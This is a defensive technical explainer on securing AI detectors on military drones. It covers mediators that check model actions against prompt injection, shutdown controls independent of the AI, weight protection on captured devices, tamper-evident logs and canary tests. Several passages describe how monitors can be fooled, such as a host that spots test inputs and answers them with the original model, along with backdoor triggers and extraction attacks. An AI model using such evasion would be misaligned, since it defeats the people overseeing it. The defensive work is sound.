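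Microsoft advises owners to assume that prompt injection will happen and to treat a model's output as a recommendation. A separate program with fixed rules, which it calls a deterministic mediator, decides whether to carry the recommendation out. The checker is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request every time. It doesn't interpret documents or pictures, so hidden instructions can't persuade it. For the example drone, it would work like this:

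1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "report a launcher at these coordinates".
2. The checker looks for the action on a list of permitted ones. Reporting a vehicle is on the list, and changing the confidence threshold is not.
3. It checks the details. The coordinates have to lie inside the mission area.
4. It counts recent actions. If the limit is ten reports an hour, the checker holds the eleventh for the operator.
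5. If the proposal passes, the checker uses the credential needed to carry it out. The model never holds that credential, so it can't go around the checker.

The checker has to run on the drone or at the ground station, because a drone without a link can't reach a distant server for authorisation. It also has to be protected from malware on the AI computer, where a program with root access could rewrite the rules or steal the credential. The checker is therefore better placed on the separate flight controller, if the drone has one, and the flight controller should then reject commands that haven't passed the check.

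Rules of this kind cannot confirm that the vehicle is a launcher. If the detector mistakes a bus for a launcher, the checker will still send the report, because the format is right and the coordinates lie inside the mission area. Microsoft acknowledges that the checker limits what a model can do but does not make every permitted action safe.

An enemy who fakes satellite signals could also deceive the checker into comparing the wrong position with the correct boundary. Permitted actions can add up to something harmful. If each of 25 drones may send ten reports an hour, the station could receive 250 an hour, and most of them could be false if an attacker has altered the shared model. The station therefore needs its own limit on total reports. Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date, because a mission area drawn on Monday may exclude the enemy's actual position by Thursday.

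For actions with severe or irreversible consequences, Microsoft recommends independent approval, a physical interlock or a system that fails safely. Human approval is only useful if the person has time to think and another source of information. An operator who had to approve 250 reports an hour would have about 14 seconds for each, and would probably start approving them without thinking. An operator cannot approve anything while the drone's link is jammed, so the safest default is for the drone to record its sensor data and return home.

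### Logging in under fire

An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis told Axios that commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers could log in once while other security checks continued in the background. During the desert test in 2026, connection problems still cut some soldiers off from parts of the system. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets.

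Strict logins can reduce security if they lead soldiers to share a password or leave a tablet unlocked. Logging in once reduces that temptation but makes an unlocked tablet more valuable to an enemy who picks it up. To limit that danger, the tablet can lock when a small radio token on the soldier's vest moves out of range. The system can also reserve extra identity checks for actions that justify them. For example, reading the map would need only the first login, while changing the confidence threshold would also need a short PIN that a gloved hand can enter.

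Neither measure helps if the operator is wounded and a colleague without the right permissions has to take over. For such cases the unit needs emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the cover on a fire alarm. A workable version for the fleet would have these rules:

- It covers only urgent tasks, such as viewing video, continuing a mission or recalling a drone. It never allows anyone to sign a release or load an unsigned model.
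- It works without a network and needs only the colleague's own token, so the log still shows who used it.
- It ends after 30 minutes unless the user renews it.
- It alerts the commander immediately, or as soon as the link returns.
- The station and the drones each keep a record that the user can't delete, and another person reviews it within a day.

The record deters misuse by the unit's own people and helps investigators afterwards, but it won't deter an enemy who has captured a ground station and a token. Emergency access has to work offline, so everything needed to use it is already at the station. Each station should therefore have its own emergency key that works only on its 25 drones, and the unit should be able to cancel that key from elsewhere.

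Reviewers should look for patterns in the use of emergency access, as well as for abuse. If operators use it every day, the normal permissions are probably too narrow or the login too slow. Punishing people for honest use would be a mistake, because next time they might borrow a colleague's PIN and leave a false record.

Stop commands need different treatment from other commands. The Canadian Centre recommends shutdown controls that don't depend on the AI's cooperation, regular tests of them, and tamper-resistant logs of both the AI's actions and human interventions. An operator who sees a drone behaving dangerously shouldn't have to search for a password. But if anyone at any station could ground the entire fleet, an intruder could do it too. The unit could let any operator recall the drones at their own station with one button, and require two people to recall all 200.

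## Protecting the model on a captured device

Passwords and permissions control what people can do with a working drone. An enemy with a captured drone on a workbench can bypass these controls by reading the storage chip, probing the memory or measuring the processor's power use.

A captor who extracts the model's weights can test camouflage against it in private, and one who extracts the keys may be able to impersonate the drone or decrypt the next release. A captor who gets neither can still switch the drone on, show its camera pictures of trucks and record the answers to train a copy of the model. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that copying a model this way usually takes tens of thousands of queries and gives an inaccurate copy, whereas an attacker with the weights needs hardly any queries. But a detector that processes 30 frames a second answers 30,000 queries in under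 17 minutes, so the number of queries needed offers little protection once the enemy has a working drone.

The unit doesn't have to keep the model secret forever. If it replaces the detector every month, a defence that delays the captor by two months protects the model until it has been replaced, although the next model will probably have some of the same blind spots.

### Encrypting the stored model

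Nobody can realistically guess the key to a modern cipher such as AES-256, so a captor who wants to read an encrypted model will look for the key instead. How well the encryption protects the model therefore depends on where the key is kept.

| Where the key is | What the captor of a switched-off drone needs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In a file beside the model | A cable to the storage chip | Gives almost no protection |
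| In storage that only the trusted execution environment (TEE) can read | A flaw in the start-up or TEE software, or a physical attack on the chip | The drone decrypts the model for anyone who switches it on |
| On a server that releases it before each mission | The server's approval | The detector cannot start without the server |

Each drone needs its own key, but a unit with 200 drones can still encrypt the model just once per release. It encrypts the model with a new model key, then encrypts that 32-byte key separately for each drone, which adds about 6,400 bytes in total. A captor who extracts one drone's key can decrypt the current model, which is the same on every drone. For the next release, the unit doesn't encrypt the new model key for the captured drone, so the captor can't decrypt that release.

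Storage encryption doesn't stop theft while a running program holds the model decrypted, which Microsoft treats as a separate danger.

### Releasing the key to an approved drone

Remote attestation lets a server check what a drone is running before sending it the key. *RFC 9334*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general design. In one of its examples, a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to an encrypted model already on the device, only after the device passes this check. The design separates the verifier, which assesses the device's evidence, from the party that acts on the result (here, the key server), although one machine can do both jobs.

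1. Challenge. The verifier sends the drone an unpredictable number, called a nonce, so that a captor can't replay an earlier answer.
2. Measurement. The drone collects the hashes that measured boot recorded at start-up. It adds the hashes of the encrypted model, the settings and the accelerator's firmware.
3. Signed evidence. A protected component signs the hashes and the nonce with an attestation key that never leaves the drone.
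4. Decision. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values. It should also check that nobody has reported the drone missing, because an unmodified drone gives the same correct answer in enemy hands.
5. Key release. The server encrypts the model key so that only this drone's TEE can open it, and sends it.
6. Expiry. Microsoft treats the release as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

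Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the "background-check" arrangement, a ground station forwards the drone's evidence to the verifier and waits for a reply, so the station needs a link to the verifier. In the "passport" arrangement, the drone gets a signed result from the verifier and can show it to several stations. The passport arrangement suits a front line with heavy jamming, but the result becomes less reliable as it ages. In both arrangements, the drone should encrypt the evidence because it lists exact software versions, which would help an enemy choose an attack.

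The attestation key needs at least as much protection as the model, because a captor who extracts it can forge attestation evidence and request the model key from the server. Birkholz and colleagues rank the options for protecting such keys from ordinary operating-system isolation, through a TEE, to dedicated hardware that resists glitching, power measurement and opening the chip. The Jetson's TPM is a program inside the TEE, so it belongs in the middle of that range.

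An expiring lease usually needs a clock. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs only have access to an untrusted clock outside the protected area. A captor could stop such a clock to keep the lease from expiring.

Limiting the number of inferences avoids this problem. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (*VECODI*, 2026) built a system that does this on microcontrollers, the very small computers found in sensors and appliances. The model's owner sets how many times the device may run the model, and protected code keeps the count. A drone that runs the model on 30 frames a second needs 216,000 inferences for a two-hour flight. If it came down halfway, the captor would have 108,000 left, which is enough to train an imitation but not to keep testing camouflage on the drone for months.

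The drone also has to store the key during the flight. If it holds the key only in memory, cutting the power destroys the key, but a restart in mid-air also leaves the drone without a detector. A key saved in the TEE's storage survives a restart, but a captor can try to extract it. For a reconnaissance drone, which can still send video without its detector, keeping the key only in memory is probably the better choice.

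### What a correct measurement doesn't prove

A drone's state can change immediately after it signs the evidence. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the hashes may be much older. On the example drone, most of them date from start-up, so evidence signed three hours into a shift mostly describes the software as it was at start-up.

Oesch and colleagues add that a correct stored model doesn't show that a later inference used it.

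Proof of execution addresses this gap. In VECODI, protected code starts an approved function, makes sure it runs to the end without interruption, and signs the result together with the identities of the function and the model. The function reads the camera itself, so other software can't swap the frame before the model processes it. On the microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues tested, producing the proof added 230 milliseconds to an inference of about 1.16 seconds.

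The chip also ignores all other events during the inference. That may be acceptable for a sensor on a pole, but a chip that also has to keep an aircraft stable can't pause for more than a second. At 30 frames a second, a drone has 33 milliseconds for each frame. Even with a faster processor, it might make sense to produce proofs only for frames in which the drone reports a vehicle, plus a random sample of the others.

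If camouflage fools the detector, the drone will produce a valid proof of a wrong answer.

### Why the model doesn't fit in the protected area

The most widely used trusted execution environment (TEE) on edge devices is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. Malware with root access in the normal world usually can't read the secure world's memory. A captor with measuring equipment is harder to keep out, and even a software attack, CLKSCREW, has broken TrustZone by causing faults in the processor.

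Edge devices have little secure memory. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, put it at around 16 mebibytes, which is too little to hold a 20-megabyte detector. Kiri and colleagues used a board with 64 kilobytes of secure memory, but their model needed 76 kilobytes.

The graphics processor (GPU) is usually also outside the protected area. *TEE-X* (2026) describes a way to run large vision models inside TrustZone in blocks, with the arithmetic done on the main processor because using the GPU could expose the weights. Li and colleagues warn that running a whole model inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. At that rate, a detector that normally handles 30 frames a second would take 1.7 seconds per frame.

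Some data-centre GPUs can run a model in a protected mode. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this mode slows most language-model queries by less than 7 percent on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The GPU in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin edge computer is from the older Ampere generation, which lacks the mode. Designers of edge devices therefore split the model, running part of it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the rest outside.

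### Three ways to divide the work

DarkneTZ runs the model's first layers in the ordinary system. The TEE decrypts and runs the last layers, which tend to reveal the most about individual training pictures. Mo and colleagues tested it against membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular picture was in the training data. Hiding only the output layer reduced the attacker's success to that of random guessing. They did not test whether a thief could rebuild the model from the exposed layers.

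Li and colleagues tested this for five kinds of split, including one that protects the last layers. They assumed that the attacker could also download the public model the owner had started from. This is realistic for a vehicle detector, since many teams start from a public version of YOLO. Using the exposed parts, the attacker made copies 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. With no protection, the copies were 4.57 times as accurate, so the splits gave almost no protection against theft.

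The splits failed because the owners trained the model before dividing it. Training on private data adjusts weights throughout the network, so no later choice of layers can cleanly separate the private information from the rest.

TEESlice splits the model before training instead of after. It takes a public model as the backbone, adds private slices and trains those on the private data. The backbone runs on the GPU and the slices run in the TEE. The slices start large, and the software shrinks them as long as the model stays accurate.

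In Li and colleagues' tests, attackers did no better against TEESlice than against a model that ran entirely inside the TEE. However, the tests excluded side-channel attacks, and an owner has to train the detector with TEESlice from the start. An enemy could also use the public backbone to prepare deceptive patterns, which is not one of the two attacks the researchers tested.

Slalom, published by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in 2019, has a different purpose. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying inputs, X, by weights, W. The TEE adds random numbers, R, to the input and sends the sum to the GPU, which returns:

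(X + R)W = XW + RW

The TEE has calculated RW in advance, so it subtracts RW to get XW. For example, if X is 3, W is 5 and R is 10, the GPU receives 13 instead of 3 and returns 65. The TEE then subtracts 50 to get 15.

The TEE checks the GPU's answer, Y, using Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether Yr equals X(Wr). This takes much less computation than repeating the full multiplication. A wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million attempts.

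Oesch and colleagues point out that the GPU needs readable weights to do its computations. Slalom could catch malware that tampers with the GPU's results on a working drone, but it doesn't hide the model from a captor.

### Smaller devices and automatic splitting

A bug in code that runs inside the secure world can expose everything else there, including the keys, so VECODI keeps the inference code outside the secure world. Protected code sets aside an area of ordinary memory, blocks all other software from it and decrypts the private weights into it. It opens the area only while the approved function is running. This design reduced the code that must be trusted from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

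Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers of their test model, about half of it by size, which leaves the weakness that Li and colleagues found. But VECODI also lets the owner encrypt the whole model. Preparing the protected area took 77 milliseconds for the half they encrypted. Extrapolating from their measurements suggests it would take about 140 milliseconds for the whole model. This delay occurs once per session and seems acceptable if the device has enough memory. Their method protects against a captor who copies the storage chip, but not against fault injection or power measurement, which they excluded.

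| Design | What stays protected | What a captor can read outside it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Chosen layers, usually the last | All the other layers | 3% with one layer protected, up to 10% using all the secure memory |
| TEESlice | Private slices | The public backbone | About a tenth of the computing cost of alternatives; no measurable loss of accuracy |
| Slalom | Real inputs and the checks | All the weights | RW calculated in advance for each R, plus the checks |
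| VECODI | Any part the owner encrypts | Any part the owner leaves public | 0.83 ms per inference, or 0.07% |

The costs come from different hardware and can't be compared directly. DarkneTZ ran on a phone-class board and VECODI on a microcontroller.

Newer tools choose the split automatically. Oesch and colleagues describe Onnx2TEE, a 2026 system that some of them helped develop. It analyses how the parts of a model connect, then puts the sensitive parts in the TEE while trying to keep delay low. It works on models in ONNX, which *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes as a format that many AI frameworks can share.

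Another tool, TensorShield, chooses individual blocks of weights to protect. According to a survey, *SoK* (2026), it protects the model almost as well as a full TEE and runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE-based inference. Profiling the hardware takes 23 to 85 minutes, which is manageable for a unit that releases a detector once a month. Before relying on any automatic split, the unit should test it against an attacker who has the public model, because the earlier splits failed against such an attacker.

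### Leaks through power use and radio emissions

A processor's power use and faint radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Someone who captures the device and records these signals while the detector runs may be able to work out the model's weights without reading any memory. A single recording is mostly noise, so attackers average many. Averaging 10,000 recordings reduces random noise to a hundredth of its original level.

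Masking splits each sensitive number into shares that are each random on their own, so measuring one share reveals nothing about the number. In 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 256, the chip might split 5 into 200 and 61, which add up to 261 and wrap around to 5. The next time, it might use 17 and 244.

Masking is hardest at the step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because the chip has to determine whether the combined number is negative without combining the shares. Transfers to and from memory also need protection.

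Oesch and colleagues report that one set of masked designs has an area-delay product 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unmasked versions. This measure multiplies a circuit's size by the time it takes, so a circuit that is twice as large and takes 2.5 times as long scores five times higher. The masking is part of the chip design, so a unit can't add it to a finished Jetson. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an earlier survey that found masking computationally infeasible on microcontrollers.

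Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip does the same calculations in a new random order each time. If a layer has 64 neurons and the attacker examines one fixed moment in each recording, that moment captures the neuron they want in only about one recording in 64, so they need roughly 64², or 4,096, times as many recordings. However, Oesch and colleagues cite two studies that recovered the order from the same kind of recordings, so the random-number generator and the code that sets the order need protection too.

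### Reordering the weights

An owner can also rearrange a network's weights without changing its answers. Take a layer followed by another, where x is the input, W and V are the weights, and b and c are fixed offsets:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

z = Vh + c

Let P put the neurons in a different order and let D multiply each one by a positive number. The rearranged weights are:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

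The first layer now produces h′ = DPh, because scaling by a positive number never changes which values ReLU sets to zero. The second layer reverses both changes, so V′h′ + c equals Vh + c.

Suppose the first layer has two neurons, A and B, the input is (3, 1), and the offset c is zero. The device swaps the neurons, multiplies A by 2 and B by 3, and divides their weights in the next layer by the same numbers.

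| Neuron | Input weights | Offset | Output after ReLU | Weight in next layer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B, original | 2, 1 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| B, rearranged | 6, 3 | −3 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| A, rearranged | 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Both versions give 26, but the chip stores and processes different numbers. If the chip rearranged these numbers at every start-up or every inference, a captor would find it harder to average recordings. The chipmaker NXP applied for a patent on this idea, and the application was published in 2024.

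Rearranging the weights doesn't stop a captor from reading them out of memory and using them, because the rearranged model works as well as the original. Its outputs are also unchanged, so the captor can still use them to train an imitation, and camouflage that fools one version of the model fools every version.

Rearranging and scaling the weights is a weaker defence than masking, even against power measurement, because positive scaling preserves the sign of every weight. If the device rearranges the weights only at start-up, a captor who runs it for ten minutes can collect 18,000 recordings of the same arrangement.

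It also doesn't work with every network. ReLU6, a variant of ReLU that caps each output at 6, would reduce B's rearranged output from 18 to 6 and the total from 26 to 14. In a model with 8-bit weights, multiplying a weight of 100 by 3 gives 300, which is more than the format can store.

Rearranging also changes the hash of the weights, so an ordinary integrity check would raise an alarm. The device would have to check the original weights and the rearranging code instead. Oesch and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the method adds anything to shuffling and masking, so a buyer shouldn't accept it as a substitute for either.

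### Models that work on only one chip

Hardware binding makes a copied model useless on other hardware because the model gives correct answers only when a chip supplies a secret key. In HPNN, a 2020 scheme, the device holds that key.

Researchers later recovered information about the key without reading it from the device. They used the locked model's structure and weights and the scores it returned to their queries, according to Oesch and colleagues. Hiding the scores might make this attack harder, but the drone's operators use them to judge how far to trust a detection.

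Even a scheme that resists this attack only stops the captor from running a copied file, not from querying the original device. Encrypting the model separately for each drone also makes a copied file useless elsewhere, and engineers understand its security much better, so encryption should come first.

### Different models on different drones

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, varying the models stopped about half of the attacks carried from one device to another. Their system, VeilNN, adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, splits and merges layers, and slightly changes the weights. The varied models' accuracy differed from the original's by 3.29 percent on average. If that were a loss of about three percentage points on the drone, the detector would miss more vehicles on every mission, while the protection would help only after a capture.

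Retraining the model with different settings also helped. Forty-four percent of the weakest attacks failed to carry over to a retrained model, compared with 57 percent for VeilNN. For the strongest attacks, the figures were 30 and 35 percent. Existing training tools therefore provide much of VeilNN's benefit, though retraining takes more computing. Adversarial training, which includes deceptive pictures in the training data, stopped none of the attacks when the attacker had an identical copy of the model.

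Testing 200 different detectors before every release would be a heavy burden. The unit could use five versions on 40 drones each, but the enemy would eventually capture all five. If captures are random, collecting all five takes an average of:

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 11.4 captures

A unit that loses two drones a week would reach that number in about six weeks, so it should issue new versions at least once a month. The protection also weakens before then, because an enemy with three versions can look for a pattern that fools all three, and that pattern will probably fool other versions too. For this reason, Oesch and colleagues recommend measuring the benefit against the number of captured devices.

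### Erasing keys when someone tampers

Voltage and temperature sensors can trigger a chip to erase its keys. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could set off these sensors on purpose, causing a satellite or a heart monitor to shut down at a critical moment.

Hard landings, freezing weather and failing batteries can also set off the sensors. If the sensors raised one false alarm in every 1,000 flights and each of the 200 drones flew twice a day, the unit would have about three false alarms a week. If each one meant returning a drone to the factory, technicians would soon ask for the sensors to be switched off.

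The unit can limit the damage by choosing which keys to erase. If an alarm is triggered in flight, the unit should erase only the model's key, leaving the flight software and the recall command working. The drone can then fly home without its detector, and a technician can inspect the drone and request the key again through attestation. Erasing the drone's identity key as well would protect more, but would probably mean setting up the drone again. Erasing both keys makes more sense when the sensors detect someone opening the case on the ground.

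An enemy who found a way to trigger the sensors from a distance could still switch off many detectors at once. The unit should therefore ask the manufacturer what triggers the sensors and whether a strong radio pulse would. Sensors that need power stop working when the battery is removed, unless they have a backup cell.

### Tracing a leaked model

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove a model is theirs. One method puts the mark in the weights, so the owner has to read the suspect model's file to find it. Another trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret pictures, so the owner can test a suspect device by querying it with those pictures.

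Suppose the unit recovers an enemy drone, suspects that its detector was copied from the unit's own, and shows the detector ten secret pictures. If there are eight vehicle types and an unrelated model's answers are random, it would give all ten planned answers about once in a billion tries (1/8¹⁰).

If all 200 drones carry the same mark, a match shows only that the model came from the fleet. To find out which drone leaked it, the unit has to give each one a different mark, called a fingerprint. The fingerprint has to survive retraining and pruning (removing less important weights). It also has to survive an enemy who compares several captured copies to find the differences, and it must not point to the wrong drone. The secret pictures are also a risk because they work like the trigger of a backdoor, and an enemy who discovers them can use them to reliably produce a wrong answer.

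Watermarks are more useful to a company that can sue a thief than to an army whose enemy will use the stolen model anyway. A fingerprint is useful to a military unit mainly because it identifies the drone that stolen weights came from, which may reveal that a protection the unit relied on has failed.

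## Detecting a compromise and containing it

Locks and encryption slow attackers down, but some attacks will succeed, and a drone with an altered detector can keep flying normally. To detect the compromise, the unit needs records of what each drone did and a way to tell a compromised drone from one with an ordinary fault, such as ice on its camera.

### What to record

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to collect login events, firmware and model hashes, attestation results, sensor health and inference statistics. A security tool made for office computers will collect only some of this data. Microsoft warns that standard monitoring misses unusual outputs, shifts in a model's confidence and unexpected behaviour after an update.

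| Record | Suspicious example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | A maintainer logs in while the drone is flying | The drone's clock is wrong |
| Hashes of firmware, model and settings | A hash matches no approved release | An update stopped halfway |
| Attestation results | The start-up measurements have changed | Nobody added the new release to the approved list |
| Sensor health | The picture stays still while the drone turns | The camera has frozen |
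| Inference rate | It falls from 30 frames a second to 22 | The processor is hot and has slowed itself down |
| Confidence and number of detections | Average confidence drops by a third | Fog or unfamiliar terrain |

A one-line summary of 200 bytes every second adds up to only 1.4 megabytes over a two-hour flight, so even a small drone can store it.

A wrong hash has few innocent causes, so it should raise an alert immediately. The Canadian Centre suggests leaving weaker signs for later review so that staff don't tire of alerts. Weak signs are common on drones. Shadows, rain and lens flare often resemble deliberate interference with the camera, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026).

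Slow changes cause the opposite problem. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that the usual drone monitors react to a sudden jump in a sensor's readings but can miss a gradual drift for a long time. Suppose an alarm goes off when average confidence changes by more than 5 percent from one day to the next. Malware that lowers it by 1 percent a day will never trigger the alarm, yet after 30 days confidence will be 26 percent lower. The unit should therefore also compare each drone with its behaviour on the day it passed acceptance.

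### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

Signing every log entry with the same key doesn't help much once malware has root access, because the malware can use the key to sign a false history. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a system that avoids this by changing the key after every entry. On the drone, it would work like this:

1. The drone and the ground station start with the same secret key.
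2. The drone uses the key to calculate a tag, a short code that depends on both the entry and the key.
3. It derives the next key with a calculation that nobody can reverse, then overwrites the old key.
4. When the link returns, the drone sends its stored entries and the latest tag. The station still has the first key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the tags.

An intruder who gains root access after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. They can't recover the earlier keys, so they can't change earlier entries without the station detecting it, but they can forge any entry from 501 onwards. The log is therefore most useful for finding out how the intruder got in.

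An intruder can also cut off the end of the log. If the drone saved its older tags in readable form, the intruder could delete the latest entries and restore the tag that matched the shortened log. Zhao and colleagues encrypt the saved tags to prevent this. As a simpler safeguard, the unit can also have the drone radio its current entry number whenever it has a link. If the station received entry number 480 before the jamming started, a log that ends at entry 450 is incomplete.

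Heavy activity can overwhelm a logging system, and an attacker could deliberately create that activity. Under a heavy load, Zhao and colleagues' system lost almost no entries, while the others they tested lost between 31 and 98 percent. They ran the tests on a machine with 36 logical processor cores, so a drone's computer needs its own test. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that logs stored on a blockchain depend on a network of several machines. This makes them a poor fit for drones with unreliable links.

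### Testing the detector with known answers

A canary input is a test picture with a known answer. The unit runs canaries through each drone's detector from time to time and investigates any drone that gets one wrong.

If a hidden fault affects 0.1 percent of inputs, each randomly chosen canary has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of 1,000 canaries does so is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

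That is about 63 percent, and 3,000 canary pictures would raise it to 95 percent. At 30 frames a second, they take 100 seconds, so a drone could run them before every flight.

The calculation only works if the canaries are a fair sample of the inputs the fault affects. As with any behavioural test, even a million canaries will miss a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

Malware on a compromised drone could also hide its changes to the model by keeping a copy of the original, using it to answer any picture that looks like a test, and running the altered model on everything else. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) studied how companies that host other people's models could use this trick in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. The comparison with a drone is reasonable because a dishonest host controls how the model runs, much as malware with root access does.

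Hoque and colleagues examined five published methods for making test pictures that a model is more likely to answer differently once someone has altered it. On average, 13 to 49 percent of these pictures, depending on the method, got different answers from altered models, compared with 7 percent of ordinary pictures. The researchers proved that this difference makes the test pictures detectable. If the difference is Δ, some rule can separate test pictures from ordinary ones with a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two kinds of picture, and guessing scores 50 percent. For the most sensitive method, Δ was 0.42, so some rule can reach at least 71 percent.

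In practice the cheating host did much better. When it knew which method the owner used, it recognised between 96 and 100 percent of the sensitive test pictures and answered them with the original model. The owner then needed between 2,589 and more than 708,000 of them to be 95 percent sure of seeing ten changed answers, compared with 221 ordinary pictures. In the case where the host's recognition worked worst, because it had learned to spot a different method, the owner needed only 66 sensitive pictures.

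The unit should therefore use ordinary frames from past missions as canaries and replace them often. Malware may still notice that a picture came from a file instead of the camera. A better method is to download the drone's footage and answers after it lands, then have the ground station check every frame with its own copy of the detector, instead of only spot-checking. A computer that handles 300 frames a second can recheck a two-hour flight in 12 minutes, and the malware has no separate test pictures to recognise. This won't reveal a backdoor in the official release, because both copies would contain it.

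Neither method tests the camera. To test it, the unit can park a truck near the launch site and confirm that each drone detects the truck after take-off.

### Why most alarms are false

In a fleet of 1,000 devices, monitoring that wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1 percent of healthy devices each day produces about one false alarm a day. If an attacker compromises one device every 100 days and the monitoring detects 90 percent of compromises, then 100 days bring about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

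The general formula, where p is the chance that a device is newly compromised on a given day, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, is:

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is 1 in 100,000, 0.9 percent of alarms are real. The formula doesn't include fleet size, so the share would be the same for the unit's 200 drones if each faced the same risk.

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 percent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90 percent would raise it to 8 percent. Axelsson (1999) made this argument for office networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, one false alarm per 100,000 records would make a third of all alarms false. He expected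 that if false alarms were frequent, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm.

High accuracy in a laboratory can hide the problem, because test data usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) applies the same formula to industrial networks. One of its detectors was 99.57 percent accurate in a test but raised a false alarm on 0.61 percent of harmless traffic. At the 340 decisions a second measured on the test network, that is about two false alarms every second.

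Real monitoring teams face similar odds. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre, where a security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent related to successful attacks. Almost half were technically correct but had a legitimate explanation. The network monitoring could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre runs an unusually open network, so a military unit's numbers will probably differ.

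People usually deal with a noisy detection rule by adding an exception to it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exceptions on 1,642 occasions and withdrew them on only 304, and about 87 percent of the exceptions were still in force after three years. Of the exceptions that depended on a file's name or location, 64 percent would let an attacker without special privileges escape detection by choosing the right filename.

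A technician who silences the drone's camera alarm during a foggy week could leave it off all summer. Each such exception should have a named owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it.

### What a second check changes

Suppose technicians follow up every alarm in the 1,000-device fleet with a second check, which catches 90 percent of compromised devices and wrongly fails 1 percent of healthy ones. Over 100 days, the second check reduces the 100 false alarms to one and the 0.9 real alarms to 0.81. The share of alarms that are real rises from under 1 percent to 45 percent, but the two checks together miss 19 percent of compromises, up from 10 percent with the first check alone.

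The improvement depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If fog causes half of the first check's false alarms and always triggers the second check too, about 50 false alarms remain, and fewer than 2 percent of alarms are real. Comparing confidence scores with the number of detections would have this weakness, because fog lowers both.

A good second check therefore uses different evidence. After an alarm about the detector's behaviour, a technician could read the drone's storage from a clean laptop and compare the hashes. That comparison would miss weights altered only in memory. *Michscan* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes by checking a running neural network from the chip's power use, which is probably harder for malware to fake than a log entry. The method would need measuring equipment, so it is better suited to a workshop than to use in flight.

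### Choosing a response

Responses range from a message on the operator's screen to erasing the drone's storage. The stronger ones do more damage when the alarm is false, and some need a link to work.

| Response | What it limits | Harm if the alarm is false | Problem if the drone is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing until somebody acts | A few minutes' work and less trust in the next alert | Nobody sees it until the link returns |
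| Reduced functions, such as switching off the detector | False reports | The operator has to search the raw video | The drone has neither a detector nor an operator watching |
| Return to base | Further harm on the mission | Troops lose their reconnaissance | The drone flies home unsupervised, perhaps with malware affecting its navigation |
| Quarantine | Spread to laptops, stations and training data | One drone fewer until a technician clears it | The station can only block it once it reconnects |
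| Key revocation | Impersonation, uploads and access to new models | A technician has to enrol the drone again | Other offline equipment may keep trusting the old keys |
| Wipe | Theft of whatever is still on the drone | Evidence is gone, and the drone may need a full reinstallation | The command never arrives, and a captor can block it with a shielded room |

If grounding a healthy drone loses one day of flying, and leaving a compromised one in service does as much harm as losing 50 days, quarantine is worthwhile roughly when the chance of compromise exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. After a single alarm, the chance is 0.9 percent, which justifies only an alert and a second check. If the second check confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 45 percent, which easily justifies quarantine. The factor of 50 is a guess. For a drone that directs artillery, a commander might choose 500, and a single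 alarm would then justify quarantine.

Some responses have to be automatic because a person may not be available to decide. The Canadian Centre recommends local protections that still work when a device can't reach its cloud services, and the US Army's tools automatically quarantined a suspicious application in NGC2. But, as with tamper sensors, an enemy could trigger a quarantine on purpose. To limit this risk, the unit could let the software isolate up to five drones a day and require an officer's approval for more.

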